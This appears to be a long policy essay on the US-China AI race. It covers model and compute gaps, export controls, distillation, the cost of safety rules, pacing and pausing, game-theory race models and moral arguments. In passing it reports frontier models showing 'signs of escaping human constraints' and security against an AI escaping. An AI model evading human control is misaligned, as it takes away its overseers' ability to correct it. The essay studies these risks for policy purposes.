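On most recent measures, the best Chinese models are four to nine months behind the best American ones. The safety rules American states have passed cause delays of only a few days, so they barely reduce that lead, but a year's halt would eliminate it. The effect of slowing development without halting it is harder to estimate. It depends on how much more compute American laboratories have and how much of their work Chinese laboratories can copy.

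### How many months

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. It then checks how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese score. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

These figures depend on how fast the leaders are improving. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by eight points and four months. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take seven months, so the two figures are consistent only if the leaders had recently been gaining about 24 points a year.

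Epoch measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but the effect of a pause depends on how long the follower would take to reach the point where the leader stopped. A Chinese laboratory that is eight points behind and gains 14 points a year would need seven months, even if it is only four months behind by Epoch's measure.

The US government's testers use a similar method. CAISI (2026) treated models like students taking an exam, giving each task a difficulty δ and each model an ability θ. The model's chance of solving the task is then

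p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. It was 460 points behind the newer GPT-5.5 on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

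DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. On problems from a Princeton mathematics contest, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, in which models translate programs between computer languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44. An easy test hides the gap between good models because they all score close to 100 per cent, and a company can also train its model on problems like those in a published test. CAISI had reason to want a large American lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

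The same pattern appeared in the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and, at hacking, one from February. Z.ai had claimed a higher level of coding ability. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. However, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the strongest American models at hacking.

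According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart and described the gap as largely closed. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how long the leaders took to gain their last 2.7 per cent.

Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November article for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese models lag by "several months or more". Amodei's estimate of rarely more than six to twelve months is at the high end.

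| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, as reported by CAISI | V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
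| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, at hacking | About 4 months |
| Freedom Frequency | American and Chinese laboratories | 6 to 9 months |
| Amodei | American and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

The tests date a model from its public release, so the measured lead can be misleading when companies hold models back. If an American company delays a release by six weeks for extra safety tests, its measured lead shrinks by six weeks, though its engineers may have been using the model during that time. Chinese companies can hold models back too, but outsiders don't know how often either side does it.

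### A much larger gap in chips

The United States is much further ahead in compute than in models. Estimates of American compute range from about six to about ten times China's, partly because analysts disagree over whether to count American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them.

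Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia. If Chinese laboratories had to rely on Huawei alone, the American advantage would be well above ten to one. The lower estimates of that advantage suggest that much of China's computing power still comes from American-designed chips.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of one to two years. The measured lead in models is usually shorter. One reason, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that export controls hurt a whole industry more than they hurt a single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough to train one very good model, but it then has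 fewer left for experiments, other companies and customers.

Training one good model may not take many chips. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could perform that many operations in around 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. China has far more chips than that. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, enough to run roughly a million H100s, have reached China despite the controls.

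Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Most of that gap is weak evidence, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, and the figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much.

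### The November chip rule

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this loophole. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the rule also requires licences for exports to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are especially likely to end up in China. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

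Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its rented chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible American lead at up to nine months. That would be more than double Epoch's recent figure for open-weight models but about the same as CAISI's.

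The rule's effect will also depend on how firmly officials enforce it and on how many chips China can make. Rhodium estimated the ratio of American to Chinese compute under two policies. The looser one would let Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers, while under the strict one Washington would crack down on smuggling and remote access and stop licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

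| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production disappoints | 2030, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls will only push China to make its own chips sooner. Suppose he is right, and Chinese production succeeds under strict controls but would have disappointed without them. On Rhodium's figures, the American advantage in 2030 would be five to one either way, and strict controls would have given the United States a larger advantage in the meantime. Export controls would then be less useful than expected, but not harmful. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, since a country that makes its own chips can keep expanding, and China has the electricity for it. Chhabra told the senators that China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the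 United States in 2024.

### How much Chinese progress comes from distillation

To distil an American model, a Chinese company sends it a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This saves compute because the company does not have to discover good answers by trial and error. Chhabra accused Chinese laboratories of using distillation to "freeload" on American investment. According to Anthropic's paper on 2028, talent and gaps in the export controls have also helped them stay close to American laboratories.

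Governments and developers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington regarded it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic and the Chinese developers both have a commercial interest in the answer.

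A model distilled from American models should be good at the tasks people usually give those models and worse at the tasks they refuse. Kimi K3's test results fit this pattern, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain its weakness at hacking. But three months later, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking as an American model from June, and the company says the skill grew during its own training. If so, distillation may have helped Moonshot get close to the frontier, but the company can also make progress without it.

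A better test would be to stop distillation and see how far Chinese models fell behind. American companies and officials have begun trying to stop it, but their efforts coincide with the new chip rule. If the gap grows in 2027, outsiders will find it hard to tell which measure caused it.

### What safety rules cost

Alexander estimated the cost of safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, starting with tests for dangerous abilities. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a large company would need $25 million to do the same work, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected the next big model to cost.

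People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested adding 1 per cent to the price of training. He added another 1 per cent for possible future rules, such as outside audits and devices that report where a chip is. With that 2 per cent increase, a tenfold advantage in compute would fall to 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as he estimates, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

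His price for a model may be much too high. At $2 an hour per chip, 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $140 million, and $25 million in tests would add more than a sixth to that. But companies spend far more on research than on the final training run, so the tests would still be a small part of the whole budget.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and security that prevents an AI from escaping also hinders spies. Chip tracking would help catch smugglers. Alexander therefore thinks it is too early to know whether safety rules reduce or increase the American lead. By contrast, he says that selling advanced chips to China, which some opponents of safety rules support, could cut the American advantage in compute to about two to one. By his conversion, that would shorten the American lead by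 8 to 17 months.

A rule that makes a company wait is different, because money can't shorten the wait. China's two-stage ethics review can take about two months, which is a quarter of an eight-month lead. If American companies adopted the same procedure, they would lose none of their lead over Chinese companies that followed it. Americans should worry about Chinese companies ignoring the rule. Even then, how much of the lead American companies lost would depend on what their engineers were allowed to do while they waited.

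The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining sets the company back by only two or three days, as Lifland reported. Engineers who keep experimenting during the delay can start the run with better methods and recover most of the lost time.

By contrast, a rule that kept each new model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Even the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if a company kept it up. Waiting periods cause longer delays because they apply again to each model and slow down the research that produces the next one. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and those for the longer wait assume that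 companies apply it to every small improvement.

### Spending the compute advantage on safety

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has more time than the models suggest. Parrack estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which amounts to a lead of several years, but that its lead in research is only a few months. Pacing here means limiting how much compute companies use to develop better models, while they continue to serve customers.

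The nine-to-one figure compares countries, but individual laboratories do the research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because researchers often have to see the result of one experiment before designing the next.

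If research speed rises with a fixed power of compute, Parrack's two figures imply an exponent of ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5, or about 0.51, so speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute. An American laboratory that moved half its research compute to safety and security would still have 1.75 times as much research compute as its Chinese rival, and would do research about a third faster (1.75^0.51 ≈ 1.33).

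The table extends the calculation to other cuts, starting from an eight-month lead and assuming that the Chinese laboratory keeps its present speed and gains nothing by copying.

| Research compute the American laboratory keeps | Its speed, if the Chinese laboratory's is 1 | Its lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.9 | 19 months |
| Half | 1.3 | 12 months |
| 29 per cent | 1.0 | 8 months |
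| A quarter | 0.93 | 7 months |
| A tenth | 0.58 | 3 months |
| None | 0 | Gone after eight months |

Cutting a company's research compute slows its progress only a little at first, but a great deal as the cuts near the total. A company that gave up three-quarters of its research compute would lose only about a month of its lead over a year.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cut of about this size. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and no company could use more than 15 per cent of its compute to make models more capable. In their example of a company before the cap, that share is 64 per cent. That cut would leave a laboratory with just under a quarter of its research compute. By Parrack's figures, it would then progress about nine-tenths as fast as its Chinese rival.

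Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year compared with what American companies would have done without a cap. That delay would not use up the whole American lead, because most of what the country would give up is the growth in its lead shown in the table's top row.

If American laboratories had been doing research 1.9 times as fast, as in the top row, their lead should have grown by almost 11 months a year, but Epoch's figures show no such growth since 2023. Parrack could reply that compute speeds up research this much only once AI does a large share of the work, which has happened only recently. But copying probably also helps explain why the lead hasn't grown. Chinese laboratories learn from American discoveries, so a faster leader gives them more to learn from. If so, the table overstates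 both the benefit of full speed and how much the lead would shrink under a deep cut.

Going at full speed can also cause delays. Parrack points out that OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. That is far longer than the few days of delay that Alexander's figures imply for safety rules. If a slower pace had prevented these failures, OpenAI might have lost no time overall. This is unproven, because a company can slow down and still make the mistake that forces it to stop.

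### What a full stop costs

A complete halt to research is the only cut that a compute advantage can't offset, because idle chips produce no progress, however many there are. The AI Futures Project lists a temporary pause of this kind as the simplest way to slow American companies. One version in its *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use all their compute to run existing models, so they could keep serving customers but could not build better models.

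If Chinese laboratories kept their pace, each week of such a halt would shorten the lead by a week. Six weeks would take about an eighth of a 12-month lead or a quarter of a six-month one, which is a serious but bearable loss. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 would cut an eight-month lead to two months, and a year-long pause would put China ahead.

These figures would be lower if Chinese progress depended on copying, but the difference would come late in the halt, once Chinese laboratories had little left to copy. A laboratory eight months behind still has eight months of American work to learn from, so it might hardly slow down during the first six weeks. Copying therefore gives little reason to think a short halt would barely reduce the American lead, but it does make it more doubtful that China would get far ahead during a long one.

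The United States could also win back some of the time. If its laboratories stopped for six months and then did research 1.9 times as fast as their rivals, they would recover the lost lead in about seven months. At 1.3 times, they would need about 20 months. In both cases China would be closer than before until the lead was recovered, and people who fear a brief Chinese advantage would worry most during that period.

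### How the compute advantage could fail

China might pool its compute. The ratio of 3.5 to one compares single laboratories, so four equal Chinese laboratories working as one would have slightly more compute than the leading American laboratory and do research slightly faster. Beijing could order companies to combine, while American competition law makes it hard for rivals even to coordinate a slowdown. An effective merger would take time, because the chips are spread over many data centres and programs written for Nvidia's chips need a lot of work to run on Huawei's. American laboratories that had kept their chips and staff could respond by returning to full speed.

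Export controls might fail, or a president might trade them away. In Rhodium's looser scenario, the American compute advantage over China falls from 7:1 in 2027 to 3:1 in 2030 if Chinese chip production succeeds. If the gap between laboratories shrank in proportion, the leading American laboratory would have 1.5 times its Chinese rival's compute instead of 3.5 times. It could do research about 1.2 times as fast as its rival, but giving up half its research compute would then make it slower. A pacing rule that is safe in 2027 could therefore be risky in 2030, so Congress would have to review it as the ratio changed.

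Spies might steal a leading model's weights, which would erase a research lead however fast American companies had been working. Parrack cites RAND's finding that frontier laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state, and counts this in favour of pacing, because a slower pace would give them time to improve their security. A thief would still need chips to run the model. Parrack estimates that if the United States and China had equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as much of it, for instance to find and repair weaknesses in its software before Chinese AI could exploit them. That advantage would matter less if the stolen model could help design a weapon, because running a single copy might be enough.

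A harder objection follows from Kaplan's claim that better algorithms, more than greater computing power, had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Algorithms are much easier to move than data centres. Engineers can take them along when they change jobs, and export controls can't stop ideas from reaching China. If ideas matter most, a Chinese laboratory with a ninth of the chips might find one that American laboratories had missed, and pacing would give it more time to do so.

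The AI Futures Project doubts that this would put China ahead. It argues in *Why America Wins* that algorithmic secrets leak in both directions, that the United States probably leads in algorithms anyway, and that researchers need compute to discover them. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory may test hundreds of ideas on small models before it finds one that works on a large model, and a laboratory with fewer chips can test fewer ideas.

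Leaks make a lead in algorithms less secure than a lead in chips, as DeepSeek showed when it released a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released its first.

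## When racing an unsafe rival lowers the risk and when it raises it

Racing a reckless rival, one that would build dangerous AI if it got ahead, makes the rival less likely to win. It also makes the racer's own AI more dangerous, because hurrying leaves less time for safety work. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but formal models can show what that depends on.

### Teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

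A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is the teams' enmity, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety does.

Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others choose. Take n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting corners when se/µ equals 1/n, which gives

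s = µ / (en),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety.

Knowledge makes things worse. These are the chances of disaster that the model's formulas give when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
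| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay in front. But if skill matters little and the teams feel little enmity, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win in a crowded field.

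When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Amodei's view that a lead allows for caution. Halving the enmity also increases safety as much as doubling the lead.

However, every team in this model would be perfectly safe if it had no competitors. The model covers how competition makes careful teams reckless, but it doesn't include a team that would be reckless whatever the others did, as many Americans fear China would be.

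### Models in which rivals respond or disaster costs more

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the model, a disaster can harm a country more than a safe win would benefit it. If a disaster would be bad enough, both pause. If they are more afraid of losing to the other, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

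In another case, the leader pauses and the country behind it races, because the leader is likely to win even at a careful pace and its rival sees a small chance of overtaking. Pausing is still the leader's best choice in the model, even though this case is close to what opponents of unilateral restraint fear. But the model treats a pause as a handicap with which the leader can still win, and a leader that stopped all its research for years could not count on that. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

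In the 2013 model, the teams chose once and could not react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of that research. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, only pacing is stable, even though both firms are selfish and no government intervenes. At levels in between, either can happen. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first.

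Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger will act as if the risk were low, so its rival's fear alone won't produce pacing.

Their conclusion about secrecy is also nearly the opposite of the 2013 paper's. If a firm can hide what its unreleased models can do, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Real laboratories react to one another, so this analysis is probably the better guide. Rendall and colleagues point out that racing tends to promote secrecy, so it may destroy the openness that pacing needs.

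The number of competitors still matters in newer work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule, it would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. A laboratory that slowed down alone would reduce the risk much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly. The 18-month and 75 per cent figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they describe a scenario rather than a forecast.

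If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the coordinated pace. But a foreign rival could also read the discoveries.

### A leader with a racing follower

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closest to the situation that opponents of a pause describe. In its scenario, a leading country faces a follower that is six months behind, races regardless of what the leader does, and learns about safety half as fast. Gan calculated the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

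| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% |
| Limits research on capability to 5 per cent of its compute and spends 25 per cent on safety | 41% |
| Uses only older models in its research | 87% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

A unilateral pause can greatly reduce the risk even when the follower never pauses. Twelve months is also the longest the leader can pause in this scenario without being overtaken. The nominal six-month lead lasts twice as long because the follower runs out of discoveries to copy.

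The last two rows show how pacing can raise the risk. Both rules would make the leader safer if there were no follower. But they slow the leader late in the process, when its AI is already very capable, and the follower can then draw level. That leaves the world with two dangerous programmes at once. The rule about older models resembles Amodei's waiting period, so whether that waiting period reduces the risk may depend on its length and when it applies.

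All these figures depend on the large assumption that neither programme poses a danger once one country finishes, for example because the winner can stop the other's programme. If the leader cannot stop a reckless follower from finishing too, it may lose most of the benefit of finishing first, however carefully it works. Even a 24-month pause by both countries would then leave a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 per cent under the original assumption.

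### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows what has to be true for racing to pay. The numbers are purely illustrative.

Suppose the United States wins with probability 0.9 if it races and 0.7 if it takes care. An American win leads to disaster with probability 0.3 after racing and 0.1 after taking care. A win by the rival leads to disaster with probability 0.4. Count a safe American win as 1, a disaster as 0 and a safe win by the rival as 0.3. The expected scores are

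racing: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.648

care: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.684

The risk is slightly lower if the United States is careful than if it races, even though the rival is four times as dangerous as a careful United States and wins three times as often as it would if the United States raced.

| Change to the example | Racing | Care |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.648 | 0.684 |
| The rival's win is certain disaster | 0.630 | 0.630 |
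| Care cuts the chance of winning to 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.612 |
| Care cuts the chance of winning only to 0.89 | 0.648 | 0.821 |

Even if the rival is completely reckless, racing scores only the same as pausing. The scores are also equal if a safe win by the rival is worth nothing. On the original figures, racing scores better only if living under the rival would be worse than the disaster itself.

Four quantities decide the result:

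- how much care reduces the chance of winning;
- how much safer it makes the country's own AI;
- how likely the rival's win is to end in disaster;
- how bad a safe win by the rival would be.

The result depends most on how much care reduces the chance of winning. With the other figures unchanged, racing is better once care cuts that chance below 0.65. A few days of safety tests would barely change the odds for a country with a lead of several months, though they might not make its AI three times safer. A year's halt could reduce the odds far more than the example assumes.

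A higher score doesn't always mean a lower risk of disaster. When care cuts the chance of winning to 0.6, racing scores better because it prevents many rival victories that would have been safe. But the chance of disaster is 31 per cent with racing and 22 per cent with care. Someone who only wanted to avoid disaster would still choose care, unless a rival victory was more than 70 per cent likely to cause one.

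This distinction separates two groups of people who say America must beat China. Those who fear Chinese domination can consistently accept the extra risk of disaster. Those who say they want to race because China would lose control of its AI have a sound argument only if the rival is extremely dangerous or safety precautions are very burdensome.

### If racing makes the rival more reckless

The analysis so far assumes that the rival behaves the same way whatever the United States does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people react to each other in a simple game. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback at the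 end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. But in an analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, so it needs repeating. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the result suggests that racing could push a rival towards unsafe choices, both by setting a bad example and by leaving it further behind.

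In one version of the example, racing was better, by 0.648 to 0.612. If American racing doubles the chance that the rival's win ends in disaster, from 0.4 to 0.8, the score for racing falls only to 0.636, because the rival wins just one race in ten.

But a rival that cuts corners also goes faster. If its extra speed reduces the American chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.86 as well, racing scores 0.610 and care is once again the better choice. The rival could also cause a disaster before anyone has won. If American racing adds a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster, the score for racing under the original figures falls from 0.648 to 0.583.

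But a rival that was about to give up might speed up when it saw the leader slow down, as in the case Roussel and colleagues describe, where the leader pauses and the country behind it races. The leader's caution would then have a larger downside than it first appeared to.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

The race argument also has a moral form, which says that it would be better if nobody built the technology, but if we don't, someone worse will. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of the 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Glover (2003) examines a very similar argument. A scientist considering work on chemical weapons agrees that the country should not do such research, but correctly points out that someone else will do it otherwise.

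The British philosopher Jonathan Glover points out that the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" would also excuse a hired killer, since somebody will always take the job. Few people would accept it in that case, but consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, find it hard to refute. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that on Glover's view an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong.

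Asking "what if everyone did that?" isn't enough to decide whether to race a rival. Glover imagines a state in a military stand-off that applies this test without considering how other states will respond. It might decide to disarm, and be destroyed if it were the only one to do so. Opponents of unilateral restraint make the same point about AI.

#### Setting an example

Glover himself replies that an act which seems to make no difference often has side effects. A scientist who refuses on principle may slightly change what colleagues find acceptable, and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. The scientist might also do something more useful instead. Some effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves. For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too.

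He admits that side effects don't always decide the matter. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have good reason to take the job, but someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell would have far more influence by refusing.

An engineer at an AI company is usually in the unknown scientist's position, because the company can hire a replacement. The United States is in a position closer to Russell's, because very few countries can build frontier AI and the others watch American actions. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a better excuse for the engineer than for the government. But American restraint could still have a bad influence, since Beijing might see it as an opportunity.

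#### Responsibility

The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a different objection in his part of Smart and Williams' *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, where he rejected the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In one of his examples, George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in weapons research. If he refuses, the job will go to someone keener, who would do the research faster. This is the same as the "someone worse" argument. Williams thought that a morality that simply requires George to accept ignores how deeply he objects to the work.

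Glover calls a similar idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that lies might come to dominate the world but that a brave person could refuse to take part in them. Glover worries that one person's refusal to do wrong may harm others. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover could admire a visitor who was unable to do it and still think the decision wrong. Likewise, a government that let a reckless rival win to keep its own conscience clear would be risking everyone's lives.

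Laboratories that together cause a race may share the blame for it, even if none of them could stop it alone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that people should consider the effects of what they do together, but in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew this and concluded that they never need to. If he was right, each laboratory is responsible only for the difference it makes itself.

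Small contributions to a harm still count. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but together they take everyone's lunch, so Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the damage. Likewise, a laboratory that speeds up a race by a few days cannot treat its contribution as zero.

#### When the outcome is not fixed

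The chemist's excuse that someone else would do the same work anyway is strongest when that is certain. It is not certain for a Chinese laboratory that relies on copying American models, which might be unable to do the same work if American laboratories paused.

In the worked example, the United States would win 70 races out of 100 even if it took care. In those 70, racing triples the risk from American AI without keeping out a less safe rival. Racing changes the winner in only 20 of the 100. It also weakens a country's claim to be the safer winner. A careful United States is a quarter as likely as its rival to cause a disaster, while a racing one is three-quarters as likely.

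Responsibility can also decide between two options that carry equal risk. If the rival's win means certain disaster, the total chance of disaster is 37 per cent whether the United States races or takes care. If it races, 27 of those percentage points come from its own AI and 10 from the rival's. If it takes care, 7 come from its own AI and 30 from the rival's. A strict consequentialist would be indifferent, but anyone who thinks it worse to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one should choose care.

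The argument from replacement remains strong when the rival would go ahead regardless, developing AI carefully would probably mean losing the race, and the country's own AI would be much safer than the rival's even if rushed. Chinese officials could make the same claims about the United States.

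## Would China join a limit, and could it be checked?

China's leaders speak readily about keeping AI under human control, but they have not publicly offered to pause or slow its development, and the US government has not publicly asked them to. If the two countries agreed on a limit, inspectors could probably detect a very large training run that broke it. They would struggle to detect small runs, which will produce more capable models as algorithms improve.

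### What Chinese leaders and scientists say

On 24 September 2026 Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House that China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. He wanted the two countries to draw on each other's strengths "rather than guarding against each other" and to keep people in control of the technology, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). When the two men met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks, as Xiong (2026) reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.

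Xi can ask for human control without giving anything up. The phrase might mean that engineers can switch a model off, or that the Communist Party decides what the model may say. Under either meaning, a Chinese laboratory could still train a larger model. The remark about guarding against each other was probably a complaint about export controls, so some of the cooperation Xi has in mind may be access to American chips.

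*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November by the party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, but Qiushi's editors are unlikely to print a view that the leadership finds unacceptable. Amodei hopes China's own fear of AI will lead it to hold back, and the essay is some evidence that people close to power share that fear.

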